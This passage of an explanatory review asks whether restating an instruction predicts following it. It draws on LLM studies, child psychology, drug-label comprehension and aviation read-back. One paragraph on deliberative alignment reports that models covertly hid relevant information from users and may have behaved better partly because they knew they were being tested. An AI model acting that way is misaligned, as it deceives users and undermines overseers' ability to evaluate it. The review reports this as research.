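There is good reason to doubt that these numbers carry over to frontier models. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) gave models coding tasks that also required extra helper functions, and the user later withdrew the request for one of them. Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1% of runs with two such requests and 40.3% of runs with eight. The larger Qwen3-max never did so in 600 runs, and neither did Kimi K2.7 Code in 594, so preference training would have had no failures to reduce in either model on this task.

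A frontier model would probably write a correct summary without training, since the models in DriftBench copied their briefs almost perfectly, so the harm from asking for a summary may be limited to weak models. Formatting rules are also unusually simple. A program can tell whether a reply contains commas, but deciding whether a research plan still fits its budget takes judgment, and the best training for one may not suit the other. The gap between tracking an instruction and obeying it is more likely to hold for stronger models, because DriftBench found the same gap with constraints that were still in force.

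### Training models to recall a policy and act on it

OpenAI uses a related approach in much larger models. In *deliberative alignment*, which it introduced in December 2024, a model learns to recall a written safety policy and reason about it before answering. Researchers first give a model the policy and a request, then collect reasoning that applies the policy correctly. They train the model on these examples with the policy removed, so it has to recall the rules. In a second stage, a judge model given the policy scores the answers, and the model learns to produce answers that score well.

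OpenAI reported that models trained this way were better at resisting attempts to get around their safety rules and refused fewer harmless requests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research used the method to reduce covert misbehavior, such as hiding relevant information from the user. The misbehavior became much rarer but did not disappear, and the models may have improved partly because they were aware of being tested.

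These results show that a model can learn to recall rules and follow them, but not that the recall causes the compliance, because the training also rewards compliant answers directly. StateWise suggests that this reward may account for much of the compliance, although its evidence comes from far smaller models. A user who asks for a restatement only adds text to one conversation and doesn't train the model, so the success of deliberative alignment is little evidence of what that request will achieve.

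### Restated prohibitions

Varshney and Yadav found their most striking evidence of priming when software, not the model, kept the list of rules. When the software listed only the current rules, the re-enactment rate was 14.8%, close to the original 13.0%. When it also listed the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, the rate rose to 38.0%. The lists were accurate and the heading was clear, so the model is unlikely to have done this because it misunderstood what the user wanted.

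But naming a withdrawn rule doesn't always have this effect. After the first stage of summary training, models re-enacted 25.4% of the withdrawn rules that their summaries named and 27.6% of those that their summaries didn't name. Zhu even found that a reminder helped. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B wrote the withdrawn function after different additions to the conversation.

| Added text | Withdrawn function still present |
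|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| An irrelevant note of similar length | 14.0% |
| A note that the user had withdrawn the rule | 8.7% |
| A note saying what to do instead | 4.7% |

The irrelevant note made no difference, so the reminder seems to have worked because of its meaning. But the reminder's effect was modest, and borderline in one of Zhu's statistical tests. Replacing the whole conversation with a list of the current rules worked best, with no re-enactments in 378 runs. However, it increased the share of outputs that the checking program couldn't read from 0.2% to 6.0%.

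The results may differ because Zhu added one sentence about one rule, while Varshney and Yadav repeated every withdrawn rule with every message. The studies also used different models and tasks, and neither tested which of these differences matters.

Work on forbidden words helps explain how a prohibition can fail. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions that each had an obvious one-word answer and forbade the model from using that word, for example by asking it to name the capital of France without saying "Paris." The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when it was unlikely to give the word without the ban, and in 44% when it was very likely to.

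Rana found that the prohibition itself had made the word more likely in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes, a likelihood ratio of about 2 for failure. So priming does occur in this model, but in most failures the instruction lowered the word's probability, just not by enough. Rana also checked a popular explanation, that the model pays more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not." It did so in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so that pattern can't explain why the model fails.

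Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that the instruction "do not mention X" made the forbidden word more likely in most of the nine open models they tested. This is weaker evidence about behavior, because they measured the word's probability rather than whether models wrote it. Their main measure also compares the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of other text, and any recent mention of a word can make it more likely, even without a prohibition. Several of the models were very small, and GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no effect.

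Negative wording isn't always the problem, either. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared phrasings of instructions that asked for an exact count. One phrasing with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points, but another had almost no effect. A positive phrasing that put the target later in the sentence lowered it by 18.2 points. A faithful paraphrase can therefore make an instruction harder to follow even if it adds no prohibition. For a user who has to restate a prohibition, Zhu's results suggest saying what the model should do instead.

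### Repeating the instruction

The evidence that restating helps is mostly about answer accuracy, not compliance. In 2023, Deng and colleagues proposed *Rephrase and Respond*, which asks a model to reword and expand a question before answering it. This is a free paraphrase of the kind users ask for, and it improved accuracy by making vague terms explicit. GPT-4, for example, could take "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days. Another method from that year told models to read the question again, which also improved their reasoning. The tests of both methods measured whether the answer was right, and a model could answer correctly in 300 words when the user had asked for 100.

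In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked models to repeat a question and then answer it in the same reply. A version of Llama 3 8B trained on a public set of single instructions did both in only 27% of cases. The same base model trained on instructions with several steps did both in 95%. Both figures include incorrect answers, so they show that the model learned to attempt both steps, but not that repeating the question improved the answer.

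In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent the whole prompt twice, so the repetition came from the user rather than the model. When a list comes before the question about it, the model first processes the list without having processed the question. The second copy of the list comes after the entire first copy of the prompt, so the model can process it in light of the question.

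Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of models and tests and significantly worsened them in none. The threshold for significance was lenient, but chance would have produced only about seven significant results, counting both improvements and declines. The largest gains came on tasks designed to benefit from repetition. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at identifying the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%.

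When the researchers told models to think step by step, most of the benefit of repeating the request disappeared, with 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 ties. Reasoning models often begin by repeating parts of the request, so a second copy in the prompt may add little. Repeating only the question also seems to help less. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated the question three or five times in reading tests with five models and found no significant improvement.

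The best evidence that repetition improves compliance comes from Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. They had models solve math problems while obeying constraints that a program could check, such as using no commas. Compliance fell as the models reasoned longer, perhaps because the constraint was then further from the answer. The researchers therefore repeated the constraint, word for word, at the end of the reasoning.

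With the repeated constraint, Qwen3-32B met every constraint in 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, but it solved 63.8% correctly, down from 70.0%. A much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, improved from 17.1% to 21.7% on constraints, while its correct solutions fell from 31.7% to 22.4%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B fared worst. Its correct solutions fell from 51.9% to 30.0%, and it met hardly any more constraints than before.

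This suggests that moving an instruction closer to the work can help a model follow it. Accuracy and compliance need separate scores, since the same change improved compliance but lowered accuracy. The researchers supplied the exact constraint at the best moment, whereas a user who asks for a restatement before the reasoning begins gets the model's own version.

### Why added text needs a placebo

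An experiment on restating instructions needs a control to show how much a model would have improved without the restatement, because any added text changes the context and a second attempt at a task can succeed by luck.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, use simulated robots to illustrate both problems. They collected failed attempts at simple tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and ran them again. Some reruns changed only the random seed, a number that determines the random part of the robot's behavior. Others kept the seed but added a correction, such as moving the gripper further to the right, or the opposite advice. Still others added a neutral sentence, about as long as a typical correction, that told the robot only to follow the instruction as written and succeed.

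| Change on the second attempt | Success, five public models | Success, after ordinary retraining |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed, no added text | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| Neutral sentence | 19.7% | 6.3% |
| Correction | 10.2% | 5.9% |
| Reversed correction | 8.2% | 3.8% |

On the public models, adding the neutral sentence rescued a fifth of the failures, but retrying without any reminder worked just as well (first row), so there is no sign that the reminder itself helped. Corrections did worse than plain retries. Extra text alone can't explain this for the public models, because the neutral sentence also added text and did no harm, so the harm came from what the corrections said. When the researchers checked 50 corrections by hand, 44 had identified the cause of the failure, so bad advice can't explain most of the harm.

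The second column shows that one placebo test can't settle the matter for every model. It covers the same five kinds of model, which Park and colleagues had retrained on ordinary task instructions. In these versions, success was about as low with the neutral sentence as with the corrections, so almost any added sentence may have been enough to lower it.

The studies of restating vary in how well they control for the effect of simply adding text. Leviathan and colleagues padded prompts with periods to the same length and found no benefit, which rules out length but not the effect of adding another meaningful sentence. Zhu's irrelevant note is a better control because it contains real text. Fu and colleagues had no such control. They also added the word "Wait" before the repeated constraint, but other tests on one of their models suggest that this word alone lowers compliance, so it probably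 doesn't explain the gain. A neutral reminder to write the final answer might still have produced part of it.

A randomized trial of restating therefore needs three groups of runs. The model restates the instruction in the first, starts directly in the second, and writes unrelated text about as long as a restatement in the third. None of these experiments includes the third group when testing free paraphrases from a frontier model. DriftBench used its checkpoints with stronger models on longer work but also lacked this control, so even the clear improvement in Qwen3-235B could have come from the pause for reflection rather than from restating the brief.

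## People who can state a rule and do not follow it

People also state rules correctly and then break them, and psychologists have spent decades trying to explain why. Their experiments separate knowing the words of a rule from other things that following it requires, and some tested that knowledge with better questions than the ones users ask models. The results can't be used to estimate how often a model will break a rule it has stated correctly, because people forget, get tired and have motives of their own, while a model usually has its instruction in the context.

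### Children who keep sorting by the old rule

The best-known experiment with children is a card game that Zelazo, Frye and Rapus described in 1996. An experimenter puts down two target cards, such as a blue rabbit and a red boat, and gives the child red rabbits and blue boats to sort. Each of the child's cards matches one target in color and the other in shape. After the child has sorted by color for a while, the experimenter says they will now play the shape game.

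*The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) reports that most three- to four-year-olds keep sorting by color when the rule changes to shape. They do this even though the experimenter tells them the new rules on every trial and they correctly answer questions such as "Where do the flowers go in the shape game?" By age five, children typically switch without trouble.

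Limited memory is not an adequate explanation. Zelazo and colleagues found that children of this age could usually manage four rules at once if the rules never called for two different responses to the same card. *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action* supports this conclusion with a forerunner of the card game. Children of about 32 months did better at answering questions about categories than at sorting pictures into them, and a memory aid did not improve their sorting, though each group had only 12 children.

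Conflict between the old rule and the new one seems to matter more. Zelazo and colleagues concluded that the old rule stays active after the switch, and that ignoring a feature in the first game makes it harder to use in the second. Similarly, the small model that Varshney and Yadav trained listed formatting rules as withdrawn but kept following them, though the cause may be different.

A serious objection to this is that the question is easier than the sorting. "Where do the rabbits go in the shape game?" mentions only shape, but a red rabbit on a card also has a color, which matches the wrong pile. In *All Together Now* (2001), Munakata and Yerys included both features in the question by asking where the red rabbits go, and the gap between answering and sorting disappeared.

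A second problem is that the target cards are in plain sight, so a child who hears "rabbits" can point to the picture of a rabbit without knowing any rule. *When seeing is knowing* (2012) found that children who failed the sorting used the cards this way, and guessed when they couldn't see them. It concludes that there may be no gap between knowledge and action in this game.

Any question that the respondent can answer by looking at the source probably has the same weakness, including DriftBench's probe. When the target cards were hidden, some of the children who sorted wrongly also answered wrongly, so the answers could help predict the sorting. A researcher can't simply do the same with a model, because hiding the instruction would test whether the model can remember it, which it doesn't need to do when the text is available during the task. Munakata and Yerys's change is easier to use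 with a model, because it leaves the source in view and adds the competing feature to the question.

Even when children answer every question correctly, how fast they answer may be informative. In a version of the game without conflicting features, children who could switch rules answered questions about the rules faster than children who couldn't switch.

### Adults who neglect a rule they can report

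Damage to the frontal lobes can produce a more extreme mismatch between stating a rule and following it. Baddeley and Duncan, in *The central executive component of working memory*, recall patients who had to raise a hand when a light came on. A patient might see the light, say "I must raise my hand!" and make no attempt to do so. Another patient, who had scissors and string, was asked not to cut yet but started at once, and carried on while saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

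Healthy adults also sometimes fail to follow a rule they can state. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, called this *goal neglect*, disregarding a requirement that one has understood and remembered. It tends to occur when a task is new, mistakes bring little feedback and several requirements apply at once.

In one of their laboratory's tasks, each trial lasts about five seconds. Thirteen pairs of letters or numbers appear one after another, with one item on the left and one on the right, and the participant reads aloud the letters on one side only. After the tenth pair, a plus sign means to watch the right side for the rest of the trial, and a minus sign means to watch the left. People who neglect the sign keep reading from the side where they started, but can still explain afterwards what it meant.

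People are more likely to neglect a rule when their instructions are longer, even if the task they perform is the same. Bhandari and Duncan (2014), in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*, describe an experiment from 2008 in which people saw two digits, each surrounded by a colored shape. Participants had to press a key on the side of the larger digit if the shapes matched in either color or form, but not both, and otherwise do nothing. One group had also learned to add up digits that appeared without shapes, though the experimenters told them that no such digits would appear, and none did. This group was still much more likely to neglect a rule, for instance by pressing a key when the shapes matched in both color and form.

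In their own experiment, Bhandari and Duncan had 32 people aged 40 to 67 restate the rules of a task until they got them right. The experimenter read out the rules, cleared the screen and asked about each rule in turn. If the participant made a mistake, the experimenter corrected it and asked all the questions again. Most people needed only one round of questions.

The rules were arbitrary but simple. In one set, participants had to touch the lower-case letter unless there was a dot below it, in which case they had to touch the dot. These exceptions came up on a quarter of the trials. Each person worked through eight such sets of rules, making 256 cases of one person working through one set. In 30 cases, the person got the exceptions right half the time or less, most often by treating them as ordinary trials. In 19 cases, the person got the ordinary trials right half the time or less.

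The researchers then asked about the rules again. Forgetting could explain 9 of the 30 failures and 8 of the 19. It did not explain the other 32, about two-thirds of the total.

The study required participants to answer every question correctly before starting the task, so those answers could not help predict who would fail. Scores on a standard test of reasoning with shapes did help, and had a correlation of 0.57 with accuracy on the exceptions. Similarly, in DriftBench, knowing which model was used helped predict whether it would follow an instruction far better than its restatement did.

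The questions also helped the participants somewhat. One asked what to do on seeing a dot below the lower-case letter, which drew attention to the dot, whereas during the task participants had to notice it unprompted. Asking a model "What is the word limit?" helps it in the same way. An open request to list the requirements is a harder test, though a model can still pass it by copying the instructions.

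Bhandari and Duncan also revised the earlier finding about long instructions. Adding rules increased neglect of a rule only when the added rules belonged to the same part of the task as that rule. The added rules did harm even on trials where they did not apply. Accuracy on the exceptions was 84.0% on those trials and 81.4% on trials that used the added rules, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of rules people had been told seems to have mattered more than how much they had to do at any one moment.

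In people, adding one rule lowered accuracy on another. Models probably don't have this weakness, because the share of format constraints they met in Xu and colleagues' tests barely changed as the number of constraints grew.

The timing of the failures may be more useful. Neglect developed over the first few trials and then persisted. Everyone had passed an oral test beforehand, but someone who watched those first trials could have predicted most of the later failures.

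### Repeating a label and counting the pills

The clearest case of people who can repeat an instruction but fail to demonstrate it comes from a 2006 study by Davis, Wolf and colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They showed the labels of five common prescriptions to 395 English-speaking adults at clinics that served mostly poor patients. California Healthline's *Patient Safety* reports that 46.3% misunderstood at least one label, as did 37.7% of those who could read adequately.

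The researchers asked patients two questions about a medicine whose label said to take two tablets by mouth twice daily. The first was "How would you take this medicine?", which a patient could answer by reading the label aloud. The second asked patients to show how many pills they would take in one day, which required them to work out that the total was four. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* (Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues, 2021) quotes both questions.

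Patient Care's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients* reports that 70.7% of patients with low literacy stated the instruction correctly and 34.7% counted out the right number of pills. The most common mistake was counting out two. The gap was much smaller among better readers. MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading* reports that 84% of all patients could state the instruction, and that 80% of those with adequate literacy, 63% of those in between and 35% of those with low literacy counted out the right number.

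The low-literacy percentages correspond to 53 of 75 patients stating the instruction correctly and 26 counting correctly, so at least 27 of the 53 then counted wrong. A correct statement would therefore raise the estimated chance of a correct count from 35% to 49% at best, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. This is better than the ratio of 1 in DriftBench, because some patients did get the statement wrong, but a pharmacist who heard a correct statement would still have only roughly even odds that the patient would count correctly.

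These patients had the label in front of them, which makes them more like a model than most people in psychology experiments are. The robot agents in ICLWorld could work out what to do but could not make the movements. The patients could easily put four pills on a table, but they missed a step between the words and the action, one that reading the words aloud did not require.

A wrong count in the demonstration doesn't prove that the patient would take the wrong dose, because someone can follow the label by taking two tablets at breakfast and two at bedtime without ever working out the daily total. Lin, in *Tips from Other Journals*, summarizes the study as showing that patients who can read a label can't necessarily take the medicine properly. But the researchers did not observe anyone taking medicine at home, and PSNet's *Literacy and misunderstanding prescription drug labels* (2011) points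 out that they did not directly evaluate whether misunderstanding led to medication errors. The count tests understanding better than the statement does, but neither measures compliance.

A clearer instruction can remove a step that people miss. Maghroudi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of drug labels and found that people understood labels better when they gave explicit times of day and used plain words and numerals. In one of those studies, Bailey and colleagues gave 202 adults with limited English a tray and asked them to show when they would take each dose. Those whose instructions were in their own language and named the morning, noon, evening and bedtime did better than those with standard labels. Because the instructions differed in several ways at once, we can't tell from the trial how much each change helped. The tray is also a fairer test than the pill count, because patients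 show the doses as they would take them.

### Teach-back

Clinicians use *teach-back* to catch misunderstandings. The clinician explains something, asks the patient to say it back in their own words or show how they would do it, corrects any mistakes and asks again. Unlike the read-back that clinicians use among themselves, teach-back requires the patient to do more than repeat the words.

Maghroudi and colleagues cite estimates that patients forget or misremember 40% to 80% of what they hear in a consultation. Teach-back could improve recall, understanding, or what patients do weeks later, but the evidence is not equally good for all three.

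Ha Dinh, Bonner and colleagues (2016) reviewed 12 studies in *The Effectiveness of the Teach-Back Method on Adherence and Self-Management in Health Education for People with Chronic Disease*. Patients generally knew more about their disease after teach-back, and some studies found better adherence or better inhaler use. Not all improvements were statistically significant. Results for self-care and hospital readmission were inconsistent, and there was little evidence that patients retained the knowledge for long.

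Those studies test whether teach-back causes improvement. Part of any benefit probably comes from the correction and the second explanation, which a patient could receive without restating anything. The trials that had models restate their instructions also did not establish whether restating itself caused any benefit.

In *Is "Teach-Back" Associated With Knowledge Retention and Hospital Readmission in Hospitalized Heart Failure Patients?*, White, Garbez and colleagues (2013) examined whether patients who correctly answered questions about their own care were less likely to return to hospital. They followed 276 patients. In hospital, 84.4% answered at least three of four questions correctly, and 77.1% did so in a later phone call. Those who answered correctly were not significantly less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. Readmission is a rough measure of adherence, though, because heart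 failure can send people back to hospital however carefully they follow instructions.

### Intending to act, and planning when

The failures so far have been in understanding a rule or applying it. People also fail to do things they understand and fully intend to do. In *Intention–Behavior Relations* (2002), Sheeran reviewed the evidence on behaviors such as exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the typical study, 53% of people who intended to act did so, compared with 7% of those who did not intend to.

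A stated intention is therefore quite informative about a person, even though nearly half of those who state one don't follow through. It is informative largely because people who don't plan to attend a screening are often willing to say so. The models in *The Compliance Gap*, by contrast, agreed almost every time, so a user could learn very little from their agreement.

Strengthening people's intentions also has a smaller effect on their behavior than on the intentions themselves. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in raising people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior changed by 0.36. In a review, *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016), Sheeran and Webb attribute the difference to trouble getting started, keeping going and finishing. People forget,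 miss chances to act or give in to something more attractive.

*If-then plans* are meant for the first of these problems. They name a situation and an action, as in "If it is five o'clock on Thursday, I will go for a run from the office," whereas a goal might be only "I want to exercise more." *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of such plans and found that they improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. A larger analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer in 2024 covered 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome.

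In a trial with 248 students, persuasive material increased reported exercise only when students also made a plan. Milne, Orbell and Sheeran (2002) had one group read about exercise and heart disease, a second group read the same material and write down when and where they would exercise, and a third group do neither. The following week, 35% of the students who had only read the material reported exercising, compared with 91% of those who had also made a plan and 38% of those who had done neither. Because the students reported their own exercise, the true difference may well be smaller, but it would take a lot of exaggeration to produce a gap that large.

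The usual explanation is that people who have made the plan notice the situation when it arises and act with less deliberation. If so, a plan supplies the prompt to act that Bhandari and Duncan's participants lacked when they saw the dot, even though they could say what it meant.

Merely repeating the goal helps less consistently. Hood, Charbonneau and Hutchison used the Stroop task, in which people name the color a word is printed in and ignore the word itself. When most of the words match their ink, people easily slip into reading them. Stopping every 24 trials to say the goal aloud helped participants a great deal in one experiment but had no consistent benefit in the other.

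It is unclear whether if-then plans would help a model as they help people. A student who intends to run on Thursday has to remember when the day comes and prefer running to going home. A model that starts work seconds after reading its instruction has no such delay, but a trained habit can still outweigh the instruction, much as the student's wish to go home can outweigh the intention to run. A trial of if-then plans would also need a placebo, as would a trial of any other restatement. A written plan does give the user a way to check whether the model carried out the steps. If the landlord's model writes that it will count the words after each draft and shorten the notice if there are more than 120, the landlord can look for the count in the log.

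## Read-back in aviation, medicine and the military

Bhandari and Duncan's participants repeated their rules to an experimenter, who corrected any mistakes before the task began. Pilots, hospital staff and soldiers do much the same at work when they give a *read-back*, restating an instruction to the person who issued it. That person is responsible for the *hear-back*, which means listening for errors and catching them. The most useful records come from aviation, where investigators have also counted how often a crew read an instruction back correctly and then did something else.

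### One clearance, step by step

Suppose a controller wants an airliner to descend to 11,000 feet and stop there, because another aircraft is crossing at 10,000. The exchange has four steps:

1. The controller gives an instruction, known as a clearance: "Descend flight level one one zero." A flight level is a height in hundreds of feet, measured with the altimeter on a standard pressure setting.
2. The pilot reads the clearance back and adds the aircraft's call sign. This can expose a misheard number or show that the wrong aircraft has answered.
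3. The controller compares the read-back with the clearance and corrects any difference. Controllers can also notice at this point that they said something they didn't mean.
4. The crew sets the new level on the autopilot's control panel, and the aircraft descends and levels off.

The radio exchange ends before the fourth step, so if the crew sets the wrong level, the second pilot, the aircraft's altitude alert or the controller's radar has to reveal the error.

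The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.8015 Air traffic control clearances* requires crews to read back the safety-related parts of clearances. According to *Read-back or Hear-back*, a guide for pilots and controllers, these always include routes, permission to use or cross a runway, levels, headings, speeds and altimeter settings.

The UK CAA's *SERA.14045 Transmitting technique* defines reading back as repeating the message "exactly as received," so a read-back is a verbatim restatement, as in DriftBench's probe. It is a harder test for a pilot than for a model, because the pilot has to hear the number over a radio and remember it.

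If the controller hears a wrong item, they usually reply "Negative, I say again," followed by the correct version. The UK CAA's *SERA.14075 Exchange of communications* tells pilots who are unsure what they heard to ask for the message again. They should not guess and hope the controller corrects them.

Repeating a number without saying what it refers to can be dangerous. In one US incident, a busy controller told a pilot to turn left to a heading of 270 degrees. The pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller thought the pilot was changing heading, but the pilot was descending from 31,000 feet to 27,000 and came too close to another aircraft.

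### How often read-backs are wrong

That incident comes from *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The study also summarizes earlier studies of voice tapes from air traffic facilities. In those studies, pilots made a read-back error after fewer than 1% of controllers' transmissions, and controllers corrected 66% of those errors on average. They corrected 89% on frequencies for aircraft en route between airports but 50% on frequencies for aircraft moving on the ground.

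Because controllers talk almost constantly, even this low rate produced nearly one read-back error an hour on a single frequency. If controllers missed a third of them, about one every three hours went uncorrected.

Pilots had more trouble with long clearances. En route clearances with one to four pieces of information led to a read-back error or a request for a repeat 1% to 3% of the time, compared with 8% for those with five or more. These longer clearances made up only 4% of messages but produced 26% of the read-back errors.

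Voice tapes seldom explain why an error happened, so Cardosi and colleagues also analyzed 386 incident reports that pilots and controllers had filed voluntarily between 1991 and 1996. The reports contained 407 communication errors:

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The pilot read the clearance back wrongly and the controller didn't correct it | 47% |
| The pilot gave no read-back | 25% |
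| The pilot correctly repeated a clearance that the controller had not meant to give, and the controller didn't notice | 18% |
| Other | 10% |

In an example of the third type, a controller meant to assign a heading of 50 degrees but said 200. The pilot accurately read back 200, and the controller missed the mistake. The read-back gave the controller a chance to catch it, but because it only repeated what the controller had said, the controller still had to notice the error. This category also includes a few cases in which the pilot announced an action that the controller should have recognized as a problem.

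These shares do not show how common each error is in daily flying, because people rarely report an error that someone corrected at once. The voice tapes show that pilots read back altitudes incorrectly less often than other information. Yet altitudes made up 47% of the uncorrected read-back errors in the incident reports, probably because a wrong altitude is more dangerous than, say, a wrong radio frequency.

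Controllers miss read-back errors partly because they hear what they expect to hear, and over 99% of read-backs are correct. They may also be planning their next transmission while they listen. One controller corrected a mistake about where an aircraft should turn but missed a wrong altitude in the same read-back.

A missed read-back error can be fatal. In 1989 a controller near Kuala Lumpur cleared a Boeing 747 freighter to 2,400 feet with the words "descend two four zero zero." The pilot took this to mean 400 feet. According to the UK CAA, the pilot gave a non-standard read-back and the controller did not hear the error. The crew also failed to act on two ground-proximity warnings. The aircraft hit a hillside at 437 feet, killing everyone on board.

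Other pilots on the frequency can catch errors too, if they speak up. CHIRP's *Air Transport Feedback* (2006), the newsletter of a confidential reporting program, includes a controller's report of an aircraft that left its assigned level after nobody corrected a wrong read-back. A pilot from the same company had been listening and discussed the mistake with the crew after landing, but had said nothing on the air. CHIRP cautions that this pilot may have realized what had happened only during that conversation.

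### Correct read-back, incorrect action

The aviation finding closest to the question about models is about *level busts*, in which an aircraft strays 300 feet or more from its assigned level. In 2005 the CAA found that the most common cause was crews reading a clearance back correctly and then not following it. Learmount reported in Flight International that this was twice as common as any other cause.

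The underlying counts came from NATS, the company that provides most of the UK's air traffic control. Schofield, in *What is a Level Bust?*, put the share at 20–25% of level busts reported from January 2003 to April 2005. The next most common causes accounted for about 10% each. Controllers reported 622 level busts in that period, so the share amounts to roughly 125 to 155. NATS believed that only about one in three level busts was reported.

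The same cause appears in figures from before and after 2005. Flight International (1998) reported a CAA study in which it was the major cause. CHIRP's *Air Transport Feedback* (2005) gives its share as 24%. In February 2006 it accounted for 11 of 53 level busts, behind the 15 that involved a wrong altimeter setting, in a month when low pressure made altimeter mistakes more serious. Slides from the UK CAA (2014) rank it first again, with 74 cases to 55 for altimeter settings. The slides don't give the period covered, so the counts show a ranking but not a rate.

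The ranking of causes depends on how investigators classify them. The UK CAA's *'On the Level' Project Final Report* (2000) examined 626 reports and had no category for correct read-backs. It mentions only nine cases in which a pilot read a level back correctly and then entered a different one. In an earlier NATS analysis, described by Learmount, failure to follow standard procedures ranked first, at 45%, and an incident could have several causes.

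A crew could also read back a clearance correctly and then climb with the altimeter on the wrong setting, and investigators might classify that as an altimeter error. The share of level busts that followed a correct read-back is therefore probably higher than 20–25%.

Some of these crews seem to have acted on what they expected. In one case from the CAA project, a captain working a sixth day in a row expected a clearance to 20,000 feet. The controller cleared the aircraft to descend only to 26,000. The captain read that back correctly but set 20,000 on the control panel. Twenty seconds later, with the aircraft descending fast, the captain felt something was wrong and checked with the controller just in time.

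Schofield counted eight cases in 2004 in which a crew correctly acknowledged a descent to 11,000 feet but went down to 10,000. In *Level busts*, a 2014 leaflet, the UK CAA advises pilots to "set the clearance you receive not the clearance you expect."

Other crews set the right level and then failed to stop at it. One was climbing out of a German airport through thunderstorms when the controller told it to stop at 10,000 feet. The reporting pilot was watching the weather radar and did not see that the autopilot had failed to level off. All three pilots in the cockpit noticed the problem at about 10,200 feet, and the aircraft reached 10,500.

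An altimeter error is harder for a crew to notice. In an example from the UK CAA's safety notice *Level Busts* (2014), a crew climbing on a day of very low pressure forgets to switch the altimeter to the standard setting. The aircraft ends up 900 feet too high while the altimeter shows the level the controller assigned. The crew could restate its clearance correctly at any point in the climb and sincerely report that it was complying.

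Controllers later gained a way to check part of the fourth step. By 2008, some NATS radar screens showed the level each crew had set on its control panel. AeroSafety World (2008) reports that this had a very positive effect on level busts. Such a display would have exposed the captain's mistake at once by showing 20,000 feet when the clearance was 26,000.

But this display shows only the selected altitude, and a correct selection doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will stop there. The display doesn't reveal a wrong altimeter setting or whether the autopilot will level off. NATS was also concerned that a correct number on the screen could make controllers too confident in the crew.

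Not every aircraft sends this information either. In July 2009, the crew of a small Cessna jet leaving London City Airport read back the wrong altitude, and the controller missed it. The jet did not transmit its selected level, so the controller had no second chance to catch the error before the jet climbed too high. It passed half a nautical mile from a Boeing 777, with 164 feet of vertical separation.

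### The base-rate trap

Nearly all read-backs are correct, so most failures would follow a correct read-back even if a wrong one were extremely dangerous. The many level busts that follow a correct read-back therefore don't show that read-back does little good.

We also need to count the flights on which nothing went wrong. The CAA project estimated that in 1999 there were about a million commercial flights in UK airspace, with ten level changes each, and about 500 level busts. That is one level bust for every 20,000 level changes.

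The project did not record how many of the ten million read-backs were wrong, so the rest of this example is invented. Suppose that pilots got 0.5% of them wrong, consistent with the rate of under 1% on the US voice tapes, and that a fifth of the level busts followed a wrong read-back. *Mistakes and mitigations*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, suggests that a fifth is a reasonable order of magnitude. It describes a study of 294 altitude failures in which miscommunication or a read-back error played a part in 15% of cases (27 of 187 in general aviation and 17 of 107 in commercial aviation).

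| | Keeps to the assigned level | Level bust | All level changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back correct | 9,949,600 | 400 | 9,950,000 |
| Read-back wrong | 49,900 | 100 | 50,000 |
| All level changes | 9,999,500 | 500 | 10,000,000 |

Four-fifths of the level busts in this table follow a correct read-back, but a level bust is about 50 times as likely after a wrong one (about 1 in 500, compared with 1 in 25,000). A controller who hears a wrong read-back therefore has good reason to act.

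The table also hides most of the benefit of read-back, because it counts the errors that controllers corrected among the flights that went well. Suppose controllers corrected two-thirds of the wrong read-backs and none of those led to a level bust. The 100 level busts in the second row then came from the remaining third. If controllers had corrected nothing, there would have been about 300. Read-back would then have prevented about 200 level busts, which would not appear in a file of incidents.

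That benefit depends on how well the controller listens. With the same read-backs from pilots, there would be about 33 such level busts if controllers corrected 89% of the wrong ones, as they did on the en route tapes, and 150 if they corrected 50%, as on the ground frequencies.

A correct read-back is very weak evidence that the crew will carry out the clearance. Crews read back correctly before 99.5% of the level changes that go well and 80% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.24. Given a correct read-back, the chance that the aircraft keeps to its level rises from 99.995% to 99.996%. *ATC Active Listening* accordingly advises controllers who suspect a misunderstanding to keep watching the aircraft even after a correct read-back.

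So read-back can be well worth doing and still be a poor predictor of whether someone will follow the instruction. It protects against errors in communicating the instruction, but most of the remaining risk comes from what happens afterwards.

Readers can make the same mistake with stories about agents that broke a rule they could recite, because these stories leave out the agents that recited a rule and followed it. Kruthof avoided this in DriftBench by also counting the restatements that came before compliant proposals.

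### Laboratory results and trauma teams

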